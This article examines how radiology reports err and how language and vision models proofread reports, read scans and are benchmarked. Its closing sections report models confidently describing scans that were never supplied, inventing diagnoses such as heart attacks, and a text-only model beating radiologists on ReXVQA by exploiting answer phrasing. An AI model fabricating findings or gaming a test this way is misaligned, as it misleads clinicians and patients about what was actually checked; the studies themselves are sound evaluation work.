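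When a report omits a measurement, someone has to take it from the scan. In *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis*, Siriphiphatcharoen, Kaewlai and colleagues (2026) studied 983 CT reports from a hospital in Bangkok. In 275 of them, the width of the appendix was missing, so one of the researchers measured it on the images. When a report didn't mention other features, such as a thickened wall, the researchers recorded them as absent. That was practical, but some of those features were probably visible on the scan.

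A statement that a finding is absent is better evidence than no mention of it, because it suggests that the radiologist considered the finding. The statement can still be wrong. *Delayed diagnosis of lung cancer after missed vertebral metastasis on CT* describes a patient whose abdominal CT report contained the phrase "no destructive lesions". Five months later, doctors found that lung cancer had spread to his spine, and the bone damage was clearly visible on the first scan.

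Many denials are also partial. *Are clinically unimportant findings qualified as benign in lumbar spine imaging reports?* lists "no significant", "no definite" and "no obvious" among the common expressions of uncertainty in reports on the lower back. "No significant narrowing" may mean no narrowing or a little. A program that records the phrase as "narrowing: absent" loses the second possibility.

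### Hedged and vague wording

Radiologists often have to report findings they are unsure about. Rabaey and colleagues worked with 1,473 chest X-ray reports, in which 2,066 of the 14,049 findings (15%) were tentative. The most common sign of doubt was the word "or", as in "pneumonia or collapse", followed by "likely", "may", "suggesting" and "cannot be excluded".

Doctors disagree about how much doubt such words express. In *Communication in radiology*, da Silva, Mendes and colleagues (2022) asked 56 radiologists and 50 referring doctors at a Brazilian cancer centre to rank ten terms from 1 (most against a diagnosis) to 10 (most in favour). Agreement was poor, with kappa values of 0.10 to 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

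| Term | Radiologists: average (range) | Referring doctors: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 9.2 (1–10) | 9.2 (6–10) |
| Probably | 7.8 (3–10) | 8.0 (6–9) |
| Possible | 6.9 (2–9) | 7.8 (5–9) |
| Nonspecific | 4.5 (1–10) | 4.6 (1–10) |
| Unlikely | 2.7 (1–8) | 2.9 (1–9) |

One person's answer can widen a range, and whoever put "compatible" at 1 may have read the scale backwards. The averages for radiologists and referring doctors are close, so the two groups do not seem to interpret the words differently. The differences are between individuals. A language model might learn what "possible" means on average and still misinterpret what a particular radiologist meant by it.

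Doctors agree more when they only have to compare two phrases. Rabaey and colleagues showed six doctors 50 pairs of phrases with example sentences and asked which of each pair expressed more certainty. Agreement between the doctors had a kappa of 0.72. This supports using reports to rank findings by certainty, but it does not show what probability a phrase stands for.

The Bangkok study does give probabilities, because the researchers knew which patients turned out to have appendicitis. It was present in 0.8% of patients with a negative report, 35.5% of those with a hedged report and 95.2% of those with a positive one. The hedged reports were informative, since a risk of about one in three is very different from the other two. To get these figures, the researchers had to assign each phrase to a group. They counted "probable" as hedged and "likely" as positive, but many doctors would classify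 these words differently.

Two other radiologists then re-read the 152 hedged reports, without looking at the scans, to work out what the original radiologist had meant. They moved 33 to the negative group, and one of those 33 patients had appendicitis. One reclassified report contained the phrase "acute appendicitis cannot be excluded". Such wording may reflect the radiologist's caution more than any sign on the images. *The rules of actionable reporting* distinguishes a proper statement of uncertainty from hedging, which it defines as an evasive statement that avoids commitment. It warns that hedging does not protect radiologists from liability.

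Other phrases express certainty but leave out detail. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, used software to look for findings that were visible on X-rays from two Dutch hospitals but missing from the reports. In a random sample of 529 reports that the software had flagged, 94 (17.8%) contained general wording such as "known extensive disease", "post-radiation effects" or "congestion". "Known extensive disease" may be enough for a cancer specialist who knows the patient, but software cannot determine from the phrase whether a nodule in the left lung is part of that disease or new.

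### Errors that pass from one report to the next

Radiologists who read earlier reports can repeat the mistakes in them, an error called satisfaction of report or alliterative bias. *Fool me twice* (Kim and Mansfield, 2014) classified the errors in a US Army collection and found that this kind caused 6% of them. *Let us talk about mistakes* (Sorantin, Grasser and colleagues, 2024) gives its share as 12% of the 656 delayed diagnoses in the same collection. The share is higher when counted by patient because most of the delays involved more than one kind of error. Failure to consult earlier scans or reports was about as common, contributing to 11% of the delayed diagnoses.

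In the same data, radiologists missed the finding again on a later examination in 196 of 656 cases, or 30%, according to AuntMinnie. Some of these radiologists copied an earlier mistake, but others probably overlooked the same faint shadow independently, so the share due to copying is likely closer to 12% than to 30%. Even the 12% is uncertain, because reviewers had to infer what had influenced the radiologist. In Houston, radiologists opened 104 earlier reports and cited one of them.

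Lange, Petersen and colleagues (2022) used a firmer reference standard in *Influence of Prior Imaging Information on Diagnostic Accuracy for Focal Skeletal Processes*, comparing scan reports from a Danish hospital with the results of 216 bone biopsies. When a first X-ray had missed a cancer, 30% of the later CT scans missed it too, and when a first MRI had missed it, all of them did. Lange and colleagues suggest that radiologists defer more to a type of scan they regard as more accurate. But only 29 CT scans followed an MRI, so the MRI result is based on a handful of patients. MRI was also better than CT at detecting these cancers, and a tumour that does not show on MRI may well not show on CT either.

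Individual cases show how an error can persist. In *An Avoidable Cognitive Error in Chest Radiography*, radiologists dismissed a plainly visible round structure on three consecutive chest X-rays. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a radiologist who judged a woman's breast calcifications benign in 2015. Five years later, a different radiologist noticed that they had slowly increased, and a biopsy found an early form of cancer.

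Slow change is particularly easy to miss when radiologists tend to confirm the previous measurement. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* describes a patient with two liver tumours. A radiologist who went through nine scans in order judged the disease stable, but comparing the second visit directly with the eighth showed that the cancer had clearly progressed. A text-only model given all nine results might treat them as independent confirmations, even though each measurement was influenced by the one before.

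### Two cases

In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old man has a chest X-ray because of a cough. An image classifier gives a high score for a nodule in his left lung. The radiologist has written "8 mm nodule, unchanged since 2021" and recommends no further tests. Both are right that there is a nodule, but the classifier has only today's image, which cannot show whether the nodule has grown. Most lung cancers would have grown noticeably in five years. The report is the better source here, provided that the radiologist compared the new image with the one from 2021, which anyone with access to the archive can check.

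In the study by Topff and colleagues, a radiologist working for the software company reviewed the flags and passed on 47 that seemed clinically important. The hospitals' own radiologists rejected three of them because the finding was already known and had not changed. Like the software, the company's radiologist had no access to the patients' earlier scans and made the same mistake.

The second case is real and comes from the same study. A 63-year-old patient with ovarian cancer had a chest X-ray to check whether the disease had spread, and the radiologist reported it as normal. The software marked a small shadow in the upper part of the right lung. The scan was the better source here. If the radiologist had noted an old, harmless nodule, that would have been a reason to disregard the shadow, but a report of "normal" didn't explain it. A CT scan confirmed a single lesion, which was a metastasis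 of the ovarian cancer.

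## What can an AI catch, and what must it miss, when it reads only the report?

A language model can catch many of the errors that show in a report's wording, such as a fracture that changes sides between the findings and the impression. In one recent test, a model found far more of these errors than three radiologists did. It cannot catch a missed finding like the woman's liver lesion, because the text contains no sign of it. The same is true of every system that reads only the report, including those that explain reports to patients.

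### How a language model proofreads a report

A hospital sends the model the text of one report and a prompt that lists the kinds of error to look for. The model returns possible errors, usually with a reason for each, and a radiologist accepts or rejects them.

The prompt makes a large difference. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RadCoT*, wrote one that follows the way a radiologist would review a report, in six steps:

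1. Check that organs, sides and positions make sense. One of their examples of an error is a description of the uterus in a male patient's CT report.
2. Check measurements and units, such as a lesion in metres that should be in millimetres.
3. Compare the sections of the report with one another.
4. Check that the impression matches the findings, including qualifiers such as "possible".
5. Look for gaps, such as an organ or a follow-up recommendation that this type of examination calls for.
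6. Check the terminology.

They tested seven models on 1,200 reports from a Beijing hospital. The department had logged 1,170 real errors in 900 of these reports during routine work and quality reviews. When simply asked to list any errors, the models found 75% of them on average, and 80% of their flags were correct. With the six steps, those figures rose to 83% and 88%. Hospital staff had already noticed all of these errors, so the errors were probably easier to find than average.

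A general instruction to reason step by step accounts for some of the gain. GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct (1 is perfect), rose from 0.88 with the plain request to 0.90 with the general instruction and 0.93 with the six steps. The models were weakest on wrong interpretations, for example when the findings describe a large lung mass and the impression recommends only observation. The two statements don't contradict each other, so a model needs medical knowledge to see the problem. The six steps raised the average F1 for these errors from 0.57 to 0.75.

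### Inserted errors and real ones

Much of the early evidence came from errors that researchers planted in reports. In *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, Gertz, Dratsch and colleagues (2024) inserted 150 errors into 100 of 200 reports. According to *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 found 82.7% of the errors and senior radiologists found 89.3%. The model took 3.5 seconds per report, compared with 25.1 for a human reader.

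When researchers insert errors into reports, they know where each one is, so scoring is easy. But the errors reflect the researchers' idea of a typical mistake, and half of the reports contain errors, far more than in practice.

Shen and colleagues tested models on both kinds of error in Chinese emergency reports. They first inserted 127 errors into 100 of 200 reports and tried five models. The best, DeepSeek-R1, found 51% of the errors, and 64% of its flags were correct. Adding six example reports to the prompt raised its detection rate from 61% to 84% on a smaller set of 100 reports with 64 inserted errors. Two trainees who read the same reports found 52% and 53% of the errors, and four radiologists senior to them found between 69% and 94%. The model also found 95% of the 60 errors in a set of reports from two other hospitals. Half of the reports in that set had failed quality control.

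In the last stage, the researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 on 800 real, unverified emergency reports with no inserted errors. It flagged 207, and two senior radiologists confirmed errors in 117, a positive predictive value of 56.5%. Omissions were the most common error (56), and only six errors concerned the wrong side. The most serious false alarms were suggestions to add clinically minor findings to the impression, and the reviewers thought that 17 of the 90 false alarms could have improved the report anyway. Shen and colleagues give an error rate of 14.6% (117 of 800), but this counts only errors the model found, so the true rate is probably higher.

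Wang and colleagues compared Qwen3 with three radiologists in their 2026 study of real errors. The 300 test reports contained 335 errors in total, and two senior radiologists had already found each report to be faulty.

| Reader | Errors found and correctly classified | Average time per report |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 320 (96%) | 6 seconds |
| Radiologist with 10 years' experience | 223 (67%) | 56 seconds |
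| Radiologist with 6 years' experience | 178 (53%) | 61 seconds |
| Radiologist with 3 years' experience | 152 (45%) | 68 seconds |

The gap is large, but the scoring exaggerates it. Readers got credit for an error only if they put it in the right one of five categories, so a radiologist who noticed a contradiction but labelled it an omission got none. Every report contained an error, so the test could not show how often each reader raises false alarms. The radiologists also had no images, although in practice they could open the scan to settle a doubt. The result is good evidence that a model can proofread reports faster and more thoroughly than a busy doctor, but it doesn't show which of them reads scans better.

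In Shen's first stage, by contrast, a version of Qwen3 found only 33% of the inserted errors. The prompts, the errors and probably the versions differed, so each detection rate applies only to one combination of model, prompt and error list. A hospital cannot assume it will get the same rate with its own reports.

### Why most flags can be false

In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false alarms under realistic conditions. They took 1,000 reports from an American intensive-care database, inserted no errors, and left out any report that a doctor had already marked as erroneous.

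In the simplest version, OpenAI's o3 model looked for errors and checked them in a single prompt. It flagged 191 reports, and reviewers confirmed errors in only 12 (6.3%). In the second version, a cheaper model first cut each report down to its findings and impression. Reviewers then confirmed 13 of 164 flags (7.9%). The third version added a separate prompt in which o3 checked each suspected error against the whole report. This left 88 flags, of which 14 were correct (15.9%).

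The extra passes help by removing some false alarms. In the single-prompt version, o3 treated two legitimate dates for earlier scans as a contradiction, and removing the header solved this. Even without the header, o3 flagged a report that called the great vessels normal in the chest section and described a compressed vein in the abdomen section. The re-examination step correctly attributed the two statements to different parts of the body. Of 30 remaining false alarms that the researchers examined, 16 were objections to acceptable wording and 13 were supposed contradictions that the text did not support.

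Five out of six flags were still wrong, mainly because errors were so rare. Li and colleagues calculated how the rarity of errors would affect a tool like theirs outside a test set in which three-quarters of the reports were faulty. They assumed 75% sensitivity and 91% specificity. If p is the share of reports that contain an error, the positive predictive value is 0.75p / (0.75p + 0.09(1 − p)).

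| Reports with an error | Correct flags per 1,000 reports | False flags per 1,000 reports | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 150 | 72 | 67.6% |
| 10% | 75 | 81 | 48.1% |
| 5% | 38 | 86 | 30.5% |
| 2% | 15 | 88 | 14.5% |

The number of false flags hardly changes as errors become rarer, and better sensitivity would do little to reduce them. Even a tool that found every error would have a positive predictive value of only 18% in the last row. Specificity would have to rise from 91% to about 98.5% for half of the flags in that row to be correct.

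Wang and colleagues did reach that level, with 90% of flags correct on real reports. Errors were about three times as common in their reports (4.6%) as confirmed errors were in Kim's (1.4%), but that explains only a small part of why more of their flags were correct. Qwen3 wrongly flagged roughly 0.5% of sound reports, compared with 7.5% for Kim's best version. If Qwen3 had the same false-alarm rate on Kim's reports and found the same 14 errors, it would have raised about five false alarms instead of 74.

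The two studies also counted errors differently. Wang and colleagues counted misspellings and misnumbered lists as errors, which are easy for a model to spot and hard to dispute. Kim and colleagues counted typographical errors as false alarms, along with anything a reviewer could not confirm without the images, so their 15.9% is probably too low. Even in Wang's study, flags for contradictions between findings and impression were correct only 75% of the time, while flags for wrong units and similar slips, which are less likely to mislead a doctor, were almost always correct.

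The number of correct flags also depends on who reviews them. HealthDay's *Fine-tuned large language models enhance error ID in radiology reports* describes a test in which two radiologists reviewed 200 reports that a specially trained version of Meta's Llama 3 had flagged. Both confirmed an error in 99 reports, and at least one did in 163. The model's positive predictive value was therefore about 50% if both radiologists had to agree, or 82% if one was enough.

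The table below brings the main tests together. For Li's study, it gives the average of the seven models with the six-step prompt.

| Test | Type of error | Faulty reports | Errors found | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, first stage | Inserted | 100 of 200 | 51% | 64% |
| Li and colleagues | Real, from a log | 900 of 1,200 | 83% | 88% |
| Wang and colleagues | Real | 4,431 of 95,582 | 99% (of faulty reports) | 90% |
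| Shen and colleagues, last stage | Real | At least 117 of 800 | Not reported | 57% |
| Kim and colleagues, three passes | Real | At least 14 of 1,000 | Not measured | 16% |

A proofreading tool can be useful even if its positive predictive value is low. Kim's three-pass version costs $5.57 per 1,000 reports to run. At the study's estimate of $4.74 for a minute of a radiologist's time, spending one minute on each of the 88 flags would cost about $417, or roughly $30 for each error found. Shen and colleagues similarly argue that radiologists can dismiss most false alarms quickly. Kim and colleagues are more cautious because the false alarms that survive their checks take the longest to judge. They also warn that radiologists who see too many false alarms start to ignore correct flags. That seems to be the more serious problem, and none of these studies measured it.

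Better models should raise fewer false alarms. When Kim and colleagues replaced o3 with the smaller o4-mini, the positive predictive value fell from 15.9% to 8.1%. Both models date from 2025, and current ones would presumably do better.

### What no text check can find

Suppose a second woman has a CT scan for suspected appendicitis. She too has an inflamed appendix, but her liver is normal. The radiologist dictates identical reports for both women. The report is correct for the second woman but leaves out the first woman's 9-millimetre liver lesion. A text-only model receives the same input in both cases, so it cannot flag the first report without also flagging the second.

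A more capable model would find subtler contradictions, but a missed finding usually leaves no contradiction in the report. An overcall can also leave the report consistent if the radiologist describes the supposed finding and then repeats it in the impression. Only a check that also uses the images could detect either error.

The text can still contain clues. If last year's report mentions a liver lesion and this year's does not, a model with both reports can flag the omission. It can do the same if the referring doctor asked about the gallbladder and the report does not mention it. It could also learn which types of report are more likely to contain errors, such as those on overnight abdominal scans, and suggest them for a second reading. These are reasons to look at the scan again, but they don't show that anything is there. The woman's report contains no such clue, because nobody asked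 about her liver and she has no earlier scan.

Missed findings are the largest group of radiologists' errors, and a proofreading model would probably detect few of them. The studies in this section exclude most such errors. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (2026) began with 4,480 reports that radiologists at a hospital in Wenzhou had changed. The researchers removed disputed reports, reports with errors that could be verified only on the images, and reports whose diagnosis had changed because of a misdiagnosis, which left 1,363 (30%). DeepSeek-R1 found 89% of the errors in the main test set, but that set excluded cases in which the radiologist had misread the scan.

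Even among errors in the text, the model was worse at finding those that left the report reading smoothly. In a smaller comparison at the same hospital, it found 28 of 29 wrong locations but only 10 of 19 additions, meaning content that did not belong in the report. The best radiologists found 17 of the 19. Overall, the model found 83% of the errors in this comparison, about the same as the radiologists, and wrongly flagged 3% of the correct reports.

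Correcting a contradiction without looking at the scan can do harm. If the findings put a fracture on the right and the impression puts it on the left, the reader can see that there is an error. If a model changes "right" to "left" and the fracture is actually on the right, the report becomes consistent but wrong, and the reader can no longer see the error. The workflow in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* avoids this by turning off automatic correction. The model highlights the error and suggests a change, and the radiologist decides. Automatic correction is still tempting, because a senior radiologist judged 95% of DeepSeek-R1's suggestions correct.

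A similar risk arises when the model finds nothing wrong. "No errors detected" would correctly describe the wording of the woman's report, but a doctor might easily think someone had checked the scan.

### Explanations for patients and follow-up lists

Many patients now read their own reports, which radiologists write for other doctors. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies in which language models rewrote reports in plainer language. The studies covered 12,922 rewritten reports and 508 reviewers, 387 of them lay people.

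Patients found the new versions much easier to understand, rating them 4.04 on average, compared with 2.16 for the originals. The reading level of CT reports fell by about six American school grades. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (2026) also reports that three models improved readability, in a study that included 800 patients.

Clinicians also gave the rewritten reports high marks for accuracy (4.45) and completeness (4.53). Thirteen of the studies reported error rates, which averaged 7.2%. The average rate of clinically significant errors was 0.9%, but only two studies reported this rate, so the true figure could be quite different. At 0.9%, a hospital that rewrites 100,000 reports a year would send out about 900 with a clinically significant error.

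Those errors would add to any in the original report. A reviewer who checks a plain-language version against the radiologist's report will rate it as accurate even if it repeats the radiologist's mistake. Simplification can also make a mistake more convincing. The woman's report doesn't mention her liver, and a model might add the false claim that the scan showed no other problems. Hedges are also easily lost, as when "no definite fracture" becomes "no fracture". A patient is less likely than a doctor to notice such errors, and may be less likely to mention new symptoms after reading that everything else looked fine.

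A text-only model is better suited to making sure someone acts on a finding the radiologist did report. In the English case from the cardiac ward, nobody acted on a report of a possible lung cancer. A follow-up system could extract such findings and recommendations from reports, check the patient's record for the next appointment or scan, and alert someone if there is none.

Models are fairly good at the first step, picking out critical findings from reports. Imaging Technology News (2025) describes a study by Talati and colleagues in which GPT-4 found 86.9% of the critical findings in one test set, and 90.1% of those it flagged were correct. In reports from another source, it found 98.3%, and 82.6% of those it flagged were correct. A system with those results would still miss up to about one critical finding in eight, so it could supplement a doctor's own tracking but not replace it.

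The follow-up list also repeats any errors in the reports. It would never include the woman's liver lesion, but it would include an overcalled nodule, which could lead to an unnecessary scan. If a radiologist withdraws a finding in an addendum and the system has stored only the original report, the patient stays on the list for that finding.

### Why developers may prefer to leave the images out

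American law gives developers a reason to build text-only tools. Software that helps diagnose disease can count as a medical device, which brings it under the rules of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2016, through the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions. To qualify under section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the software must meet four conditions:

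- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, or a signal from certain tests and devices.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- The professional can review the basis for its recommendations independently and does not have to rely primarily on them.

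A program that compares the findings with the impression could meet all four conditions, because it reads only text and the radiologist can check each flag against the sentences that prompted it. If the same program also analyzed the woman's CT for lesions, it would fail the first condition, even if it gave the radiologist the same kind of advice. The FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026, but guidance cannot remove a condition that Congress wrote into the statute.

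The exemption covers only software for health professionals, so a tool that explains reports directly to patients cannot rely on it. The same 2016 Act helped create demand for such tools because, as Alabed and colleagues note, it requires American providers to release medical records to patients immediately.

Image software that fails the first condition can still reach the market. Alabed and colleagues report that more than 1,000 radiology AI tools have FDA approval, though none of them used a generative language model for clinical reporting. But the cost and delay of FDA review may be enough to make a small developer choose an exempt design. The law therefore makes it easiest to sell software that cannot detect findings the radiologist missed, and a hospital that buys an exempt tool still needs another way to find them.

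## How well does AI read the scan itself?

Finding the woman's liver lesion takes a system that reads the images. Image classifiers have become very good at this. In a 2026 test on abdominal CT, one did better than 23 of 26 radiologists. General vision-language models, the kind behind public chatbots, are improving quickly but still do worse than radiologists on hard cases. Their scores are also harder to interpret, because some of these models can answer many questions about a scan without using it.

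### Image classifiers

Until recently, developers built a separate classifier for each disease. Alibaba's research institute, DAMO Academy, made classifiers for pancreatic, stomach and bowel cancer. Each took two or three years, because the developers had to collect new cases and have doctors mark the disease on the images.

In September 2026, DAMO Academy and a university hospital in Hangzhou published a much broader model called RADAR in the journal *Science*. It scores 146 findings in 18 abdominal organs and other structures on CT scans with contrast dye. Its developers call it a vision-language model because it was trained on scans and reports together, but in use it works like an image classifier. It divides the scan into organs and, for each finding, compares the organ with a description of the finding and a description of its absence. Radiologists see the result as a heat map over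 the images.

The table gives RADAR's results from 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a Chinese technology news article. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random scan with the finding than to a random scan without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Test | Size | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test on routine scans | 39,160 examinations, 146 findings | 0.913 on average |
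| Eight other medical centres | 68 to 136 findings at each | About 0.895 on average |
| Emergency CT | 27,267 examinations, 17 acute conditions | 0.904 on average |
| Cancers confirmed by pathology | Four types of cancer, two groups of patients | 0.891 to 0.984 |

The small drop at other centres is encouraging, because classifiers often do worse on scans from unfamiliar machines and patients.

In a comparison with RADAR, 26 radiologists from 14 institutions read the scans of 300 patients. Only three, all senior, did better than RADAR, according to another Chinese news article, 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). With RADAR's help, the radiologists' sensitivity rose by about 10% and they took 30.7% less time per scan. A test on images alone probably understates what radiologists can do, since in practice they also have the patient's history.

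Broad coverage matters for catching missed findings, because RADAR scores the liver even when the surgeon asked about something else. But an average over 146 findings does not show how often it would detect a 9-millimetre lesion, and small lesions are generally harder to detect than large ones.

Checking for more findings also produces more false alarms. If a hospital set RADAR's thresholds for 95% specificity on every finding, a patient with none of the 146 findings would get about seven false positives on average (146 × 0.05). At 99% specificity, the average would be about 1.5. To compare such a model's output with its reports, the hospital would have to check fewer findings or set much stricter thresholds, which would lower sensitivity.

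### General models and Radiology's Last Exam

The best-known test of general models on difficult scans is Radiology's Last Exam, from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) describes the first version, which had 50 cases that a specialist should be able to diagnose from the images. Radiologists got 83% right and trainees 45%. The best model, GPT-5, got 30%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was next with 29%.

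Within three months, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which changed that ranking. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that the model did better than the trainees. The model was still well behind the specialists.

The second version has 200 cases and also tests how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains the scoring. Each model rates its confidence from 0 to 4. A high-confidence answer earns full points if it is correct and loses the same number if it is wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best of 16 models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

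Both scores look low because wrong answers lose points. A reader who always answered with full confidence and was right in a share *a* of the cases would score 2,000 × (2*a* − 1). That reader would have to be right about 75% of the time to match the radiologists and about 69% to match Claude Fable 5, so the best models are fairly close to the radiologists on these cases. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and almost equalled the radiologists' accuracy, but it did not lead the models once confidence counted.

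If a hospital compares a model's reading with the report, a confident wrong reading will falsely flag the report. According to The Decoder, several models would have scored much better if they had expressed uncertainty more often. Open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) and models specialised in medicine attempted nearly every case and were often confidently wrong.

The CRASH Lab chose difficult cases, so the exam is a poor guide to how models would do on a routine chest X-ray. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and given the pace of improvement, the gap may already have closed.

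AI models do poorly on ordinary chest X-rays. Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *MC-CXR*, gave ten models 240 X-rays and asked them to choose the main finding from 12 options, so random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. GPT-5.5 was right in 30.4% of cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 28.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 21.2%. The best result, 35.8%, came from NV-Reason-CXR-3B, a much smaller model specialised in chest X-rays.

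The format probably makes the models look worse than they are. They had to give one answer, with no option for "unsure". Some of the standard labels also overlap, since pneumonia usually appears as a consolidation (an area of lung filled with fluid) and both are types of lung opacity. A model that chose "consolidation" when the label was "pneumonia" got no credit, even though it had identified the right part of the lung.

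Other comparisons also favour specialised models over general ones. *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (Sidharthan, 2026) reports one for brain imaging, although OpenAI had already replaced GPT-5 by then. *Domain beats generalist where it counts*, published by Harrison.ai, cites a 2026 study in which radiologists at Stanford and Mass General Brigham judged reports by four AI systems on 212 chest X-rays. The radiologists accepted up to 75.5% of the reports by Harrison.ai's own model, compared with 16 to 57% for the others. The company has an obvious interest in this result. Acceptance is also a weaker standard than accuracy, since a radiologist may accept a report that omits something they would also have missed.

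### Labels from old reports

To train or test a model, researchers need to know which findings are on each scan. Peng (2025) notes in *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation* that few collections of scans have expert labels. Asking radiologists to re-read hundreds of thousands of scans would be very expensive. Hospitals already have a report for each scan, so researchers usually use software to extract the labels from the reports.

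The CheXpert labeler, a widely used program, reads a chest X-ray report and marks each of 14 findings as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. RADAR's developers skipped this step and matched report text directly to images of the organs. According to the summary of *RADAR*, they used more than 400,000 scans and 15 million pairs of organ images and text, with no manual labelling.

Either way, the model learns from reports that contain the errors it might later have to detect. Suppose the developers treat unmentioned findings as absent. If the woman's CT is in the training data, the model gets her liver as an example of one without a lesion. If her CT is in the test data instead and the model detects the lesion, the researchers count a false positive.

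Random mistakes in the labels do limited harm in training, because a model can still learn the general pattern from thousands of examples. Systematic omissions are worse, because if radiologists rarely mention a minor finding or routinely overlook a type of tumour, a model trained on their reports may learn to do the same.

Errors in the test labels can also make a more accurate model score lower than a less accurate one. In a hypothetical test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 100 of the labels are wrong because the reports were wrong. A model that reads every scan correctly scores 90%, while a model that makes exactly the same mistakes as the radiologists scores 100%. Such a test could not show that a model reads scans more accurately than the people who wrote the reports.

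Lee and colleagues give one measurement of how often such labels are wrong. A radiologist checked each X-ray's main finding before it was included in their benchmark, and overrode the CheXpert label in 26 of the 240 cases (10.8%). The team had already excluded X-rays with uncertain labels or more than one abnormality, so the error rate in the full collection could well be higher. The figure doesn't show why the labels were overridden. The software may have misread the report, the original radiologist may have misread the scan, or the second radiologist may simply have preferred a different term.

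In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists answered a yes-or-no question about each of 200 chest X-rays. Their answers differed from the labels in 14% and 18% of cases, about as often as they differed from each other (19%), so a disagreement with a label does not always mean the label is wrong. These labels were probably better than average, because in half of the cases a radiologist had already marked the finding on the image.

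A biopsy or other pathology result avoids the problem because it does not depend on what the radiologist wrote, so the last row of RADAR's table is its most convincing result. But doctors order most biopsies because they already suspect cancer, so good results on biopsied patients do not show that a model would find the tumours that radiologists miss.

### Answering without an image

*Mirage*, a Stanford study (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026), tested models on 200 questions about images that were not provided. One question was "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" The right response is to point out that there is no X-ray. Instead, the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, described the absent image with full confidence more than 60% of the time on average. When the researchers added instructions common in AI testing, most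 models did so 90 to 100% of the time.

The invented findings were often serious. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a brain MRI, chest X-ray, heart tracing, tissue slide and skin photograph without supplying any of them, repeating each request 200 times. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common individual answers, but the model named a disease more often than it gave those two answers combined. The diseases included heart attacks and melanoma. If a scan failed to load in a hospital's system, a model like this could flag a conflict between the patient's radiology report and an image it never received.

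Not every model behaves this way. Lotfinia and colleagues also removed the X-rays in their study, and Google's Gemma 4 then declined to answer any question about whether a finding was present. When they sent it a photograph of a cat, it usually replied "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

Asadi and colleagues next tested four models on six published benchmarks, three of them medical, with and without the images. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 65.5% of the questions in the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM with the images and about 44% without them.

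This doesn't mean that the models ignore the image 70 to 80% of the time. The MedXpertQA-MM questions have five options, so random guessing would give 20%, which is almost a third of GPT-5.1's score. Many medical questions also describe the patient's symptoms, and a good doctor could rule out some options from those alone. Some of the benchmarks are public, so the models may have seen the questions during training. When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories, which suggests that it otherwise uses cues in the questions that it doesn't use when told to guess.

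Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5, a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on ReXVQA, a multiple-choice test on chest X-rays. They used its roughly 573,000 public training questions without any images. On test questions it had not seen, the model outperformed every general model they compared it with and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

This model cannot read an X-ray. It scored well because it had learned how the question writers tended to phrase right and wrong answers. Its success shows that a high ReXVQA score, even one above a radiologist's, is poor evidence of skill with X-rays. Hospitals should be cautious about similar claims based on other multiple-choice tests unless the developer also reports the model's score without images.

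To make benchmarks fairer, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left about a quarter of the questions, and scores dropped sharply. GPT-5.1's score on a microscopy test fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options, so the method must overcorrect. It removes questions that a model guessed by luck as well as easy ones, and many of the remaining questions have wording that points to a wrong answer. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned tests only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

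The study covers GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. All of these have newer successors, which may be better at noticing a missing image. But the flaws in the benchmarks do not depend on the model, and a more capable model may be even better at exploiting them.

### Swapping the image

A better way to test whether a model uses the scan is to keep the question the same and replace the image with a different patient's, rather than remove it. Removing the image only shows how the model performs without one, and a model that can guess well from text might still use the scan when it has one.

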